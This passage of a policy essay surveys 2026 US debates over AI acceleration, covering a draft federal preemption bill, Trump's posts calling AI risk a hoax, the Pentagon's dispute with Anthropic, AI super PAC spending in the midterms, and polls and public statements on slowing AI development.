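In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft AI bill as a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft ran to 269 pages and would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic,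 xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours.

Supporters of a national rulebook reasonably argue that a small company may struggle to follow 50 different sets of rules. A national rulebook can also be strict, and the June draft would have imposed audits that most states had never required. By contrast, an order that attacks state laws before Congress has replaced them could temporarily leave companies with no rules at all.

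Blocking state laws also probably wouldn't bring superintelligence much sooner. New York's RAISE Act, for example, makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how much computing power they may use. Data centres and power stations probably affect the pace of development much more, and the administration has promoted those too.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

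In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked for stricter measures than audits. Amodei called for slower development, and Altman agreed. In ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), Altman says no amount of competitive pressure on America "should justify recklessness", and that the companies need the government's help to coordinate internationally.

Trump answered in a series of posts on 14 September, calling the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. That is a fair question. They may expect the rules to hurt their rivals more, which would be a reason to look closely at the rules they propose but has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

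The same week, an account belonging to Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini quotes the rest of the message, which promised that the United States would continue to be "AI DOMINANT". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Michael, a former Uber executive, told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) treats the post as part of a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

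The post rejects effective altruism without endorsing effective accelerationism or any other theory of why AI should come sooner. The department was also in a dispute with Anthropic. *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”* (Yang, 2026), a report for a Chinese financial news site, explains that Anthropic wanted extra safeguards on military uses of its AI, while the department insisted on using software for any lawful purpose. Talks broke down, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. An official involved in such a dispute might attack the beliefs of Anthropic's staff whatever he thought about the pace of AI.

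### Growth, China or superintelligence

Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, says Trump was an AI accelerationist from the start. The attractions he lists are mostly familiar, such as beating China, building on a huge scale and a booming stock market. None of these is a reason to want machines that surpass people at everything, and a president could support another industry, such as shipbuilding, for the same reasons.

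Trump came closer to wanting superintelligence itself on 21 September. In a post quoted by Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026), he wrote that whoever wins AI wins, that he would not stifle growth, and that "I will only encourage AI or, SI (SUPER INTELLIGENCE)!" He added that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would rein things in if necessary. He endorsed superintelligence here, but still for reasons of growth and rivalry, and a single social media post hardly amounts to a programme.

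People who favor acceleration for different reasons would act differently if circumstances changed. Someone who cared only about rivalry with China would have no more reason to hurry if China agreed to stop and inspectors could verify it. Someone who cared only about growth could leave superintelligence alone if today's AI proved enough for decades of growth. Someone who wanted superintelligence for its own sake would continue in both cases.

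Forlini reports that Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown, although a slowdown that bound China equally would have preserved the American lead he wants to protect. This is limited evidence that he either has motives besides rivalry or doesn't believe China would keep its word.

Trump's administration has not opposed every restraint either. ABC News reports that the administration temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump has boasted of stopping the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He objects mainly to limits that other people set, whereas someone who wanted AI as fast as possible would also object to his.

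The companies have been much more explicit that they are aiming for superintelligence. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to turn its aim towards it, and a few months later Meta named its new AI division Superintelligence Labs. Both companies need chips, electricity and permission to build, which a policy of growth provides. The government could therefore hasten superintelligence without any official having decided that it would be good.

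### Money in the 2026 elections

Supporters of light regulation also used super PACs to try to influence who sits in Congress. These political committees may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light rules and one national standard that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another main donor.

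A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections.

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future an obvious ally.

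After that the industry became much more cautious. Late in October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Crypto committees had already shown the appeal of this strategy. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that backing candidates who are going to win anyway rewards friends and produces an impressive success rate. The main crypto network won all 74 of its races that had a favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

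Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election race, backing the Republican Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the group's spending on the race at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million. AI committees of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

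Headlines about the crypto and AI industries' combined election losses exaggerate how badly AI did. As of the morning after the vote, White found that the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on one Ohio race that had little to do with AI.

The results are also hard to interpret because Democrats did well nearly everywhere and won control of Congress. Most Republicans backed by an AI network lost, whichever network it was. Public First, for instance, helped to unseat a Republican in Colorado but had also spent $960,000 on a Republican in Alabama who lost. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks that anger about data centres helped the Democrats. On election day, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those votes are strong evidence that people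 oppose data centres nearby but weaker evidence about their views on superintelligence, since a person can vote against a data centre because of her electricity bill.

The elections show that money did not make acceleration popular. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left.

### What researchers and the public want

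Polls that ask directly about speed are more useful than election results, though their answers depend a lot on the wording.

In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% of those who answered chose slower progress, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. Only about one in six chose "much faster". Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Some researchers may therefore have favored faster progress despite seeing a substantial risk of such outcomes.

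Respondents were comparing speeds with the pace of 2023, and AI development has sped up a great deal since then. The current pace may already be faster than a researcher who chose "somewhat faster" wanted, so the 38% is not evidence of support for going faster than now.

The American public was much less divided in 2025. When Gallup asked 3,128 adults that spring to choose between two priorities, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. The question ties speed to weaker rules, which may have put off some people who favor faster development. But accelerationists usually have that trade in mind when they oppose regulation.

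The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed at all. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute has an interest in the result, but Gallup's figures are broadly consistent with it.

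A more recent *Politico* poll, which Forlini cites, found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The poll appeared after Trump had begun calling the danger a hoax. It measured fear, and people who fear AI may still want their own country to build it first.

None of these surveys asked about successionism. Respondents may have chosen "much faster" because they want medical cures, or "much slower" because they want time to build a better successor to humanity. Critch's figures for AI professionals are guesses. A useful survey would have to ask separately whether people would welcome AI in charge and whether they would mind if no humans were left. Vague questions about "the next stage of evolution" would mix the two.

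### Statements against the race

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. The first signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist.

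Bannon's signature shows that acceleration divides Trump's supporters. The condition about public support addresses Häggström's complaint that nobody has asked for people's consent, but the statement doesn't specify whose support would count. If most Americans agreed to superintelligence and most Indians did not, supporters and opponents could each claim that the condition favoured them.

The Center for AI Safety criticised a single company instead. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the main complaint was that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause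 on its own. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The signers included safety researchers, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some accelerationists. They could all agree that Anthropic's actions don't match its warnings and still disagree about what to do. A safety researcher would want the company to stop racing to develop AI, while an accelerationist might want it to drop the warnings. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many people want AI to slow down.

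On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others say that training should stop. Axios gives no count, so "many" could mean a few dozen people or a majority. But the employees' worry is harder to dismiss because they have seen models that outsiders have not, and because a faster race would probably make their shares more valuable.

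They are also debating whether to keep future models inside the companies. That would protect the public from some misuse, but it would not necessarily slow AI development. A company that stopped selling its best model could use the same chips to have that model design the next one. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.
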